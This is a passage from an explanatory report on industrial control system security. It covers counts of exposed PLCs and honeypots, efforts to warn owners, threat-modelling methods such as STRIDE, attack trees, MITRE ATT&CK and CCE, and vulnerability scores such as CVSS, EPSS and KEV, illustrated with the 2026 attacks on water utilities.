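The researchers' method identified both of the decoys they set up themselves, but these ran with default settings, and a carefully disguised decoy would pass as real. The method could also mistake a genuine control system connected through a data centre for a decoy. Emily Austin of Censys told SecurityWeek that the method was reasonable, but that its use of network type might explain why it found a higher share of decoys than Censys usually sees. Shodan hides industrial decoys from its search results, which is probably one reason its total is lower. Part of any growth in an unfiltered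 count may therefore come from decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

Decoys distort counts of exposed devices, but they also show what intruders do with a device they can reach. In 2020 Michael Dodson, Alastair Beresford and Mikael Vingaard published a study of 120 realistic decoy controllers that ran in 22 countries for 13 months. The decoys recorded about 80,000 interactions, of which only nine made malicious use of an industrial protocol. Those nine were skilled attacks that specialists had not seen before. A decoy can occasionally reveal a new attack method before it is used against a real plant.

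Most intruders have aims other than attacking infrastructure. *A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) ranks a fake factory with four real controllers as the most realistic industrial decoy, or honeypot, at the time. The security company Trend Micro ran it for about seven months in 2019, and criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency, commit fraud and plant ransomware. A spy who has already chosen a particular power station has no reason to visit a decoy, so honeypots can't show how often such attacks happen.

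Researchers also monitor blocks of unused internet addresses, where every message that arrives is unsolicited. The share of these messages aimed at industrial services rose from 0.82% in a sample from 2021 to 1.51% in one from 2025, according to *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026). Scanning companies and universities also send such messages, so attackers may not account for the whole increase.

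### Warning the owners

A list of exposed controllers would be most useful if someone could warn the owners. Internet registries record who holds a block of addresses, and for a PLC on a cellular modem that is the phone company. Pogorelec reports that Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of exposed operator screens. Censys points out that the carrier has no authority over the equipment, so a warning sent to it may never reach the utility. Umbelino wants internet providers to look for exposed control systems on their own networks and alert the customers. Providers can do this because they know whose account each connection belongs to.

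Researchers who could identify someone to notify about exposed devices have had mixed results. Mladenov and colleagues told one of northern Europe's largest energy providers about an exposed device, and the company confirmed that the device was real and had been exposed by accident. The national response team intervened to resolve the exposure. Four German industrial plants had not answered after 90 days, and their controllers were still online. A Dutch internet provider, given a list of 246 systems, replied that its security team would consider telling the customers.

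These cases are too few to give a success rate, but researchers have run larger controlled experiments. In 2014 Zakir Durumeric, who later co-founded Censys, and colleagues warned some operators whose servers still had Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, and withheld the warning from the rest. Soon afterwards 39.5% of the warned group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the others. Frank Li, Durumeric and colleagues then sent thousands of warnings about several problems, including exposed industrial systems (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contact produced significantly more fixes, but most recipients did nothing and reminders did not help. For most of today's exposed industrial hosts, the registered contact is an internet or phone company.

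### How well the counts anticipated 2026

Forescout notes that warnings about exposed controllers go back to at least 2011, and a 2016 survey found 65,000 exposed industrial hosts. In August 2024, Censys' *Research Report* (2024) opened with the Aliquippa attack and reported about 40,000 exposed systems in the United States. Three months later, in *OT/ICS Cyber Resilience*, Snow (2024) shared newer Censys figures with water utilities through the sector's information-sharing centre and added that the true number was probably much larger.

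The scan records matched the general pattern of the attacks. Forescout's search on 3 August 2026 found that 65% of the exposed Rockwell controllers were in the United States, that half belonged to one of the two older product lines the attackers targeted, and that over 70% of the American ones were on mobile networks. Forescout did this analysis after the attacks, but anyone could have done a similar one beforehand.

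The records were much weaker as a list of likely victims. Forescout found 1,874 exposed American hosts in the two product lines, and Cheek estimates about 650 sites for the same lines, while CISA saw malicious activity against just over 100 water systems. Even a forecaster who had guessed the right maker and models would therefore have had a list six to nineteen times too long. Without that guess, the list would have started at more than 40,000 hosts.

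A state government also could not easily have picked out its own utilities in scan results. Forescout looked for exposed Rockwell controllers in the cities known to have been attacked and found 22, although Minnesota alone had more than 30 affected systems. Fifteen of the 22 appeared to belong to one installation. The controllers may not even have been in those cities, because 19 were on one mobile carrier's network, and Cheek found that the recorded location of such devices is usually one of the carrier's hubs.

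Scans miss some routes, such as the private mobile network through which attackers reached the smaller Polish heating plant. Projections from scan counts have also been wrong. Bitsight's data for 2024 suggested that monthly exposure would pass 200,000 in 2025, but it peaked in January and stayed around 170,000.

### Why the total hardly fell

According to Geller's (2026) summary of Censys's findings in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, flaw disclosures and hacking campaigns have made little difference to the total number of exposed devices. However, Forescout calculates that the number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell by 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Censys tracked four kinds of equipment that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown interest in, and exposure of all four fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% to 30.9%. Other equipment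 must have come online as the number of these devices fell.

The advisory of April 2026 may have helped as well. Censys counted 3,891 exposed Rockwell hosts in the United States on the day it came out and 2,945 on 30 July, about a quarter fewer. Cheek warns that two snapshots can't distinguish hosts that had been fixed from hosts whose links were down. Even if the fall was real, attackers could still reach many exposed controllers.

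Some owners may also reconnect devices after a scare. In Israel, the number of exposed PLCs of the brand that hackers attacked in 2023 fell between May and September 2025, when concern about Iranian hacking was high, then rose again to nearly 200 by March 2026. Censys does not claim to know why, but one possible reason is that utilities that took controllers offline had no staff to monitor distant pumps.

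Owners of office software can react faster. Pogorelec describes a file-transfer product whose exposed servers moved to newer versions at a median rate of 1.9% a month. After criminals exploited two critical flaws in it, 63% of the servers still online had upgraded by January 2025. Those owners could fix the problem by installing an update, whereas someone with an exposed PLC has to find another way to reach it or give up remote access, and may not know that a contractor fitted the modem.

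### Intent, timing and consequence

The number of exposed hosts changed by about 4% over a period when attacks on water systems rose from occasional incidents to more than a hundred targets in a month. Nobody could have predicted the July 2026 attacks from these counts. Most of the equipment stayed where it was, but the attackers' reasons changed, perhaps because of the war with Iran. To judge who might attack and when, an analyst needs evidence about people, such as claims of responsibility, intelligence on known groups and the course of a conflict.

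A count of exposed devices also can't measure physical harm. Cheek's records established that a device was reachable and how it identified itself, but not whether it had a password or what it controlled. The same model might run a decorative fountain or a town's only well pump. Operator screens can be more informative, because they often show the process they control. Censys linked 34% of the exposed screens of one brand to water systems and 23% to agriculture. Even so, it would take an engineer who knew the site to determine whether the town's tank held a day's water when the pump stopped.

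## Threat modelling and analysis that starts from the worst consequence

Threat modelling uses the knowledge of the people who build and run a system to work out how someone could attack it, whereas a scan records how a device looks from outside. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) describe the work as four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team did a good enough job. An engineer who knows the town's pumping station could make a start on the first three in an afternoon. The fourth is the hardest because the answer depends on attacks that the team did not think of.

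### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a method named after the initials of six categories of threat. The town can check for each one.

| Category | Meaning | A check for the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program poses as another | Does the PLC check who sends a command? |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | Would anyone notice a changed set point? |
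| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | Does a log show who made each change? |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | Who can see the operator screen? |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a resource unavailable to its users | Does the pump keep working if the link to the town hall fails? |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access reserved for others | Can an account meant for viewing also change settings? |

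The analyst first draws a data flow diagram showing the people and outside systems that use the system, its processes, its data stores and the flows between them. The analyst also writes down assumptions, such as whether an outsider could listen in on a link. The analyst then matches each part of the diagram to the threat categories that apply to it: all six threat categories for processes; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data stores and flows; and spoofing and repudiation for outside parties. For each match, the analyst works through a checklist of more specific threats, discards those that the assumptions rule out, and records the rest with a way to prevent or detect them.

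Even a small system produces a long list. A diagram of the station might have two outside parties (the operator and the contractor), two processes (the PLC and the screen), one store (the set points) and four data flows. The matching step gives 2×2 + 2×6 + 1×3 + 4×3 = 31 combinations, each with its own checklist.

The categories are broad enough to cover attacks that use tools nobody has thought of yet. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used hijacked cameras to knock out the company Dyn. A year earlier, an analyst there could have asked what would happen if the service became unavailable, even without thinking of hijacked cameras. But knowing the category would not have helped the analyst estimate how much hostile traffic to prepare for, which Dyn needed to know.

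### How many threats analysts find

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of about four analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. Two experts decided which threats on STRIDE's checklists applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports. They calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found.

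Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. The average team reported 26 threats, of which 21 were correct, and missed 39 others. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The number of correct threats a team found was unrelated to the time it spent. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls and did slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

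The student teams overlooked more threats in denial of service than in any other category, missing almost three times as many as they found. Such a threat might stop readers from opening the day's edition in a newspaper system, but in a water system it might stop a pump. The students also had little idea how much they had missed, so a utility may have no good reason to feel reassured after finishing its first threat model.

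Professionals might do better than students, though these students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners got no more than two hours. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar values for one version of the method. A single newspaper publishing system is still a narrow basis for judging how engineers would do at a power station.

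The study could not measure how good teams were at anticipating new attacks outside STRIDE's checklists, because the experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an item on them. A team that thought of a realistic attack missing from the checklists would have lost precision and gained no recall. The figure of 0.36 is the share of catalogued threats that teams found.

The same caution applies to language models, which can now draft threat models. High recall against the checklists would be unsurprising, because a language model doesn't tire halfway through 31 combinations and its training data may well have included the checklists. That result would show that it can take over the tedious part of the job, but researchers would need a different test to find out whether it can identify an unlisted attack.

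### Attack trees

STRIDE covers a whole system, whereas an attack tree starts from one thing an attacker wants. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or have the safe installed badly so that it is easy to open later. To learn the combination, the thief can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it, by bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Schneier calls these alternatives "or" branches because any one of them is enough. Eavesdropping is an "and" branch because the thief must listen to a conversation and get the person to say the combination during it.

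The analyst then puts a cost on each end point and works upwards. An "or" branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an "and" branch costs the sum of its parts. Suppose, with invented prices, that listening costs $25,000 and getting the person to say the combination costs $50,000. Eavesdropping requires both, so it costs $75,000.

In Schneier's figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner paid that person enough that a bribe would have to reach $80,000, the cheapest attack would be to hire thugs to threaten them, for $60,000. Bribery would cost $60,000 more, but opening the safe would cost only $40,000 more, and a further pay rise would not increase that cost.

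The answer also depends on the thief, since one with cutting equipment has another option, which may be cheaper. Schneier points out that organised criminals may have plenty of money and be willing to go to prison, while a bored graduate student is unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone. If the contents are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore attacks that cost more than that, because a thief wants a profit. The attackers who hit US water systems in July 2026 do not appear to have been after money, so such attackers might spend more than a town's water is worth.

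Schneier found that attack trees often show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Users of the email encryption program PGP argued about how long the encryption key should be, although there were much easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption. Similarly, encrypting the pumping station's link to the town hall would achieve little if the contractor's old account still worked.

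Attack trees can also help analysts judge new technology. If AI models made one step of an attack cheaper, the analyst could lower the cost of that step and recalculate. The cheapest route to the goal might stay the same, because another route was already cheaper. The result depends on the accuracy of the costs, which are guesses for most attacks on infrastructure. Schneier advises giving a finished tree to someone else to add to, perhaps repeatedly over several months, and accepts that the analysts may still have forgotten an attack.

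### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. Its researchers began the industrial part after the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The existing catalogue described how the attackers had moved through office computers, but had no entries for the commands that operated the circuit breakers.

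The catalogue has two main levels. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as keeping a plant's alarms and safety functions from responding, and a technique is an action that serves that goal, such as suppressing an alarm. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 12 tactics and 78 techniques in the industrial part as of October 2026, drawn from sources that include 14 named groups and 10 campaigns. A utility can ask whether it would prevent or notice each technique.

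*MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020) explains that most entries in the catalogue are based on public reports of real incidents. The compilers avoid theoretical attacks so that defenders spend their limited time on attacks they are likely to face. They make some exceptions for published research, such as a laboratory attack on PLCs that, as of 2020, nobody had seen used in practice but that they thought reasonably likely to be useful to attackers. The paper also acknowledges that victims never publicly report the vast majority of incidents they discover, so the catalogue has the same gaps as the public record of attacks.

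### What a catalogue leaves out

A list of what attackers have done cannot include what they will do for the first time. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026) argues that conventional threat modelling depends too heavily on known techniques and past incidents. One of its examples is Microsoft's blocking of macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals had long used to infect computers. The security company Mandiant found that attackers then adopted methods "outside of historical norms". MITRE's catalogue is also updated after the event. It added campaigns covering attacks on US water utilities in October 2026, after the July wave.

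How much this objection matters depends on the attack. A catalogue of old techniques was nearly sufficient for the attacks on American water systems, where little but the scale was new. The objection is stronger for the smaller Polish heating plant, where attackers came in through a private mobile network. One of MITRE's general entries might have covered that route, since MITRE words its techniques broadly enough to apply to many products. But an analyst who found the entry would still have needed a reason to doubt the private network.

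These methods can take analysts some way beyond the record of past attacks. In *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent on attack trees, Schneier (1998) notes that an analyst can draw a branch for an attack that is not yet possible, such as swapping an organisation's backup tapes for altered ones. If the attack becomes possible, the analyst only has to fill in its cost. Somebody still has to imagine the attack before an analyst can draw the branch.

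Accidents are another source of ideas. Alexander and colleagues recommend starting from failures such as broken equipment and operators' mistakes, and asking whether someone could cause the same effect on purpose. If lightning once stopped the town's pump for two days, the town already knows what a two-day stoppage does to its supply, even if no attacker has ever caused one.

Reasoning from attackers' motives has worked less well so far. *Identifying and Predicting Cybersecurity Threats in Industry 4.0* (Alqudhaibi, Aloseel and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting attacks from the type of infrastructure and the motive usually associated with it, but leaves building such a system to later work. One of its tables links water systems to war and revenge, while another links them to social and political motives. The predicted attacks on water systems are floods of traffic and password guessing,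 whereas the attackers of 2026 mostly operated controllers that were open to the internet.

### Starting from the consequence

Idaho National Laboratory, where engineers destroyed a diesel generator by remote command in 2007, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method that postpones the question of who might attack. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), a history published by the laboratory, dates the method to an internal project in 2016. After years of finding and fixing weaknesses in energy systems, the laboratory's researchers had concluded that nobody could fix them all.

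Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to suppose that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford the tools and engineers needed. The team can then concentrate on what the attacker could do to the equipment and which results the organisation could not tolerate.

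Starting from the worst consequence suits a utility because its managers can seldom observe an attacker's intent, but they know better than anyone how long the utility can run without a pump and how large a repair bill would ruin it.

The first phase, consequence prioritisation, produces a ranked list of outcomes. The team agrees which systems to examine and what counts as unbearable, for example any outage that would cost over a million dollars to recover from. It lists events that would cross that line, including accidents and natural disasters, and drops any that nobody could cause through computers. It then gives each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each of six criteria. In the laboratory's example for electricity companies, the area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack are each weighted 3. Breadth measures how many systems are hit and how much outside help recovery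 needs. Safety and confidence in the system afterwards are each weighted 2, and cost is weighted 1, so the maximum score is 70.

Freeman and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on a real accident at a power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and the steam turbine lost its lubricating oil and was badly damaged. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income was $30 million. The area affected scored 1 point, because the utility could supply its customers in other ways, but the duration scored 5. The weighted total was 3×1 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 2×3 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 38, or 54% of the maximum.

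In the second phase, system-of-systems analysis, the team traces everything that the worst outcomes depend on, including suppliers and contractors, and looks for trust that nobody has checked. The collected documents would be very useful to an attacker, so the team needs a plan for protecting them before it starts. In the third phase, consequence-based targeting, the team works out what an attacker would have to know and obtain. Defenders can then guard that information and treat any unusual interest in it as a warning.

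The fourth phase is choosing defences. The laboratory distinguishes protections, which make the outcome impossible to cause by computer alone, from mitigations, which help people notice an attack, limit it or recover from it. Freeman and colleagues think a mitigation may have saved one Ukrainian power company in 2015. The company found an intruder in its office network months before the blackout and took action. This didn't shut the intruder out, but the extra trouble may have been enough to spare the company.

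### The pumping station, scored

The laboratory's thresholds are in hundreds of megawatts, so the town would have to set its own. The scores below are invented, but they use the laboratory's weights. The last row covers the case where the same thing happens at once in all thirty-one towns that share the contractor.

| Outcome | Area (×3) | Duration (×3) | Breadth (×3) | Confidence (×2) | Safety (×2) | Cost (×1) | Total of 70 |
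|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops for an afternoon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 (17%) |
| Town has no water for a week | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 48 (69%) |
| Thirty-one towns have no water for a week | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 60 (86%) |

An afternoon's stoppage scores low because the tank on the hill can supply the town for that long. To avoid a week without water, the town needs a way to run the pump by hand with the PLC disconnected, operators who have practised doing so, and a spare pump or a firm agreement to borrow one. The thirty-one towns could also share spare parts and agree in advance which town the contractor helps first.

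Freeman and colleagues describe a protection that suits the tank. If overfilling it would be a disaster, a separate float switch can cut the pump's power when the water gets too high. The switch has no connection to any network, so it works against any attacker limited to computers, including one using a tool that doesn't exist yet. This is the strongest reply to the complaint about catalogues, because the defence works even if nobody has listed the attack. However, a stuck float could stop a healthy pump, and the laboratory advises reviewing any design change for new risks before making it.

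Manual operation and stored water also limited the harm from the July 2026 attacks. Utilities need both for ordinary breakdowns, so they can justify the expense even if they are never attacked.

### How much the consequence method leaves to judgement

The published evidence for CCE comes mainly from the laboratory. According to Oberhaus, the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems. More recently, a large natural gas company wanted to know how an attacker could cut gas flows enough to affect power plants. The team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. These accounts show that CCE can shorten the list of possibilities, but they do not include a count of the outcomes it overlooked. Its results therefore cannot be compared with the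 recall figures for STRIDE, and it is unclear whether the shorter list includes the outcome an attacker would choose.

Some independent evidence supports putting severity first. Researchers observed industrial experts to compare a technique that considers risk at the start with one that considers it at the end. The experts who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier.

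Because CCE sets likelihood aside, a town council cannot use CCE scores alone to decide whether to buy a spare pump before fixing a leaking main. Teams can bring likelihood partly back in the fourth phase by considering which techniques attackers have already used and how difficult each attack would be. MITRE's catalogue is then useful for choosing between defences, since the team knows what it has to prevent.

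Low scores can also mislead when many towns are attacked at once. Most of the July attacks would have scored close to the afternoon's stoppage, but dozens of them in a few days became a national problem that no single town's table would have shown. Few towns will get expert help with the scoring. The laboratory had carried out more than 35 engagements by July 2025, mostly with leading utilities and defence sites, and the United States has almost 50,000 community water systems.

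### Working back from a future loss

Future-back threat modelling, which Vu introduced in 2025, also starts from the harm. Analysts use it to look for barriers that an organisation relies on but has not checked, whereas in CCE they assume that every barrier has failed and change the equipment.

The team imagines a plausible future loss as if it had already happened, and asks which beliefs about safety must have been wrong. It writes these down as assumptions and rates how fragile each one is. It uses threat intelligence and foresight reports to help choose which assumptions to test, then looks for evidence against them. Managers decide what to change, and unanswered questions go into the next round. Vu does not claim that this predicts what attackers will do.

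The method might have caught the problem at the smaller Polish heating plant. The loss would be a town without heat in winter, and one assumption would be that no outsider could reach the turbine's controls because the controls were on a private mobile network. Once written down, that assumption is easy to test by asking the phone company whether devices on the network can reach one another. This is hindsight, though, and the method still depends on someone writing down the assumption, which people seldom do when it seems too obvious to question.

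Vu illustrates the steps with a hypothetical financial technology company. The example makes the steps clear but cannot show that analysts who follow them find more threats than analysts who use STRIDE. The problem extends across the field; a systematic review by Xiong and Lagerström, which Vu cites, found limited assurance that published threat-modelling work had been validated. A fair trial of future-back modelling would have to compare the threats each team identified with attacks that happened after it finished, because experts marking from a list of known threats would count any new idea as a mistake.

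## Scores that predict which known vulnerabilities will be exploited

Teams that build threat models mostly have to guess how likely an attack is. But for a published software flaw, researchers have enough records to estimate the chance that attackers will use it, and they can check the estimate a month later. Organisations need these estimates because they can't fix every flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites findings that attacks have been recorded on about 5% of published vulnerabilities, while companies fix about 16% a month, which would be enough if they knew which ones to fix.

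### The public list and its severity scores

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that manufacturers, security companies and owners know they are discussing the same one. It had more than 318,000 entries in June 2026. NIST copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and its staff have traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products.

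The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions about the flaw. Four are about how easily an attacker could use it: over a network or only in person, under any conditions or only some, with or without an account, and with or without a user's help. Three are about harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one is about whether the harm can spread beyond the flawed component. Each answer has a fixed weight. If the first seven answers are the worst possible and the harm stays within the component, version 3.1 gives:

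exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 9.8. None of the questions is about whether an attacker wants to use the flaw. The answers also depend on who gives them. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 196 professional users of CVSS, who disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

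### The chance of an attack within 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will observe attackers using a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has published it since 2021 and updates the scores daily.

EPSS is a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) mentions inputs such as the product's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, online discussion and published attack code. The developers train the model on records from a small number of security companies, whose sensors log attacks on their customers' networks. The model learns which combinations of traits tend to come before an attack.

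The EPSS developers don't use evidence that attackers have already exploited a flaw as an input. Mell and Spring explain that when the developers included it, the model gave it so much weight that it became better at recognising past exploitation than at predicting new exploitation. Without this input, scores are too low for flaws that attackers already use, and the EPSS documentation tells users to go by evidence of exploitation wherever they have it.

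The developers test a version by comparing one day's scores with the attacks that the sensors record over the next 30 days. They measure coverage (the share of attacked vulnerabilities that a policy would have fixed), efficiency (the share of fixes that went to attacked vulnerabilities) and effort (the share of all vulnerabilities that the policy requires fixing). *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which trains the model, compares version 4 with the common policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. By its figures, an organisation with 1,000 typical vulnerabilities would fix 507 under the CVSS policy, including about three quarters of those attacked. With EPSS, it could cover about as many of the attacked vulnerabilities by fixing 60, of which 28 would be attacked.

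EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, against 0.514 for version 4. The score measures how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, not the share of its predictions that are right. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. The improvement is substantial, but the company was testing its own model, and the test can't show how the model does on attacks that the sensors miss.

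### A test against CISA's catalogue

CISA keeps a separate catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which records past exploitation and contains no forecasts. To qualify, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, matter to government or critical infrastructure, and have an available remedy. Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, usually within about two weeks. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the catalogue grew from 1,239 entries to 1,484 during 2025.

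Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used the catalogue to compare EPSS version 4 with CVSS. They reconstructed the scores that each vulnerability had 30 days after publication, took the top 5% by each score, and counted how many CISA added to the catalogue in the following 180 days. They repeated this with scores from seven days after publication.

| Vulnerabilities published | Age of score | Number selected | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
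|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 30 days | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| 17 March to December 2025 | 7 days | 1,924 | 60 | 23 | 14 |
| January to March 2026 | 30 days | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| January to March 2026 | 7 days | 758 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

Picking 5% at random would catch two of the 40 on average, so EPSS did far better than chance in 2025. The 2026 group is too small to show which score is better. At 30 days, both selections missed 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the 2025 group and 6 of the 11 in the 2026 group.

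The CVSS results depended heavily on luck in how ties were broken. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities tied at 9.8 for 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the oldest ones, but a different choice could have caught anywhere from three to nine exploited vulnerabilities.

Timing was a larger problem than ranking. CISA listed 92 vulnerabilities from the 2025 group within 30 days of publication, 70 of them in the first week. A forecast made on day 30 came too late for those 92, which were about 70% of all that it listed within seven months.

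The test is somewhat harsh on EPSS, whose developers train it to predict sensor records rather than CISA's listings. The sensors detect activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, roughly eight times the number in CISA's whole catalogue. Many of the 1,903 selected vulnerabilities that CISA didn't list may therefore have been under attack.

### A decision tree instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, recommends an action for each vulnerability. CISA's version uses four questions. Are attackers exploiting the flaw, or has somebody published a demonstration of how to exploit it? Could an attacker automate the attack? Would it give partial or total control of the component? How much do essential services and public well-being depend on that component? The answers determine whether the recommendation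 is Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. The last question lets a utility consider whether a town's only pump depends on the device. Neither EPSS nor the basic CVSS score includes that information.

Hellsten and colleagues applied these systems to a reconstruction of a Ukrainian power company's network as it might have been during the 2015 blackout. Of 659 vulnerability records, SSVC put 621 in Track and only two in Act. A small team could start with the two in Act, but would have no order for working through the 621 in Track. SSVC's results correlated only weakly with the other scores, so a utility's choice of system could change which vulnerabilities it fixes first.

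### Combining a year of scores

A utility may run a controller for fifteen years, while an EPSS score covers 30 days. Mell and Spring worked out how to combine successive scores. If p is the score at the start of a 30-day period, then 1 − p is the chance that nobody observes exploitation during it. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of no exploitation over the whole time, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least some:

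LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

LEV ("likely exploited vulnerabilities") combines a vulnerability's successive scores into one probability. Twelve successive scores of 2%, for example, give 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. A final period shorter than 30 days counts in proportion to its length. In one of Mell and Spring's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16% in twenty periods, but its combined probability was 70%.

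Multiplying the chances this way assumes that exploitation in one month doesn't affect the chance in the next, but attackers who have built a tool tend to keep using it. Mell and Spring therefore read each score as the chance of exploitation given that nobody has observed any so far. They treat the result as a minimum because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used.

Errors in the scores are a harder problem. A model that underrates a flaw in January will probably underrate it in February too, and the errors accumulate. If the true chance were 4% a month instead of 2%, the yearly figure would be 39%, and if it were 1%, the yearly figure would be 11%. Mell and Spring could not measure the formula's margin of error because the necessary exploitation data are not public. Encouragingly, the formula implies that attackers had exploited 4.7% of vulnerabilities published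 since February 2022, close to the 5% from earlier research. But a list of every vulnerability with a combined figure above 10% covered no more than 60% of CISA's catalogue. Attackers will exploit some low-probability flaws because there are so many of them.

Mell and Spring's formula estimates whether a vulnerability has probably been exploited already. Hellsten and colleagues used the same arithmetic to estimate the probability of exploitation over the next year, assuming that the current score would stay constant. This raised the median probability from 3% to 35% among 113 vulnerabilities in the Ukrainian reconstruction. They call the assumption naive, and in Mell and Spring's examples scores typically rise, peak and fall. Even so, the yearly figure is closer to what a utility needs if it can repair a controller only during a planned outage.

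### CVE-2021-22681

In February 2021 the US manufacturer Rockwell Automation disclosed a flaw affecting the way many of its PLCs check who is connecting to them. The security firms Claroty and Kaspersky and a laboratory at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea had found it independently. The flaw's entry in the public list, MITRE's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), dates from 3 March 2021. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 March 2026, as an Iranian-affiliated campaign against American PLCs was beginning.

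CISA rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 in the CVE entry, while Rockwell Automation's *Authentication Bypass Vulnerability Found in Logix Controllers* (2021) gives 10.0 because the company judged that the harm could spread beyond the component. A utility that acted on severity alone would have dealt with the flaw in 2021, but it would have had to treat thousands of others as equally urgent.

EPSS understated the threat from CVE-2021-22681. On 2 May 2026, two months after CISA had confirmed exploitation, the score was 18.16%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021). EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input, so an owner who looked only at the score would not have learned that attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability.

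The flaw's 18% score was relatively high, above 95% of all those scored. Koscinski and colleagues found that only 19.9% of the exploited vulnerabilities they studied had ever scored above 50%, but few vulnerabilities of any kind score that high. Their finding that over 22% had no EPSS score before exploitation is more worrying.

After version 5 of the scoring model came out, Tenable's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) showed a score of 63.63%. Some of the rise may come from the new model rather than new evidence. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* (2026) records that an unrelated flaw's score went from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day of the changeover. An organisation that fixes every flaw above a set score could see its list grow or shrink overnight without any change in what attackers do.

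CISA's SSVC answers (active exploitation, possible to automate, total control) have the same date as the catalogue listing, so they too came after the evidence of attacks. These records don't show when the attacks began. CISA's date is when it listed the flaw, and SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reports that the exploitation had only then come to light, so attackers may have begun long before.

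### Why the scores serve infrastructure poorly

One reason is that models have few recorded attacks on industrial devices to learn from. The sensors behind EPSS mostly protect companies' networks, and a PLC in a pumping hut is unlikely to have one nearby. Hellsten and colleagues add that criminals who want money have little use for substation equipment, which keeps its scores very low. A government preparing for war might target the same equipment because of what it controls, and a low score is not evidence that it won't.

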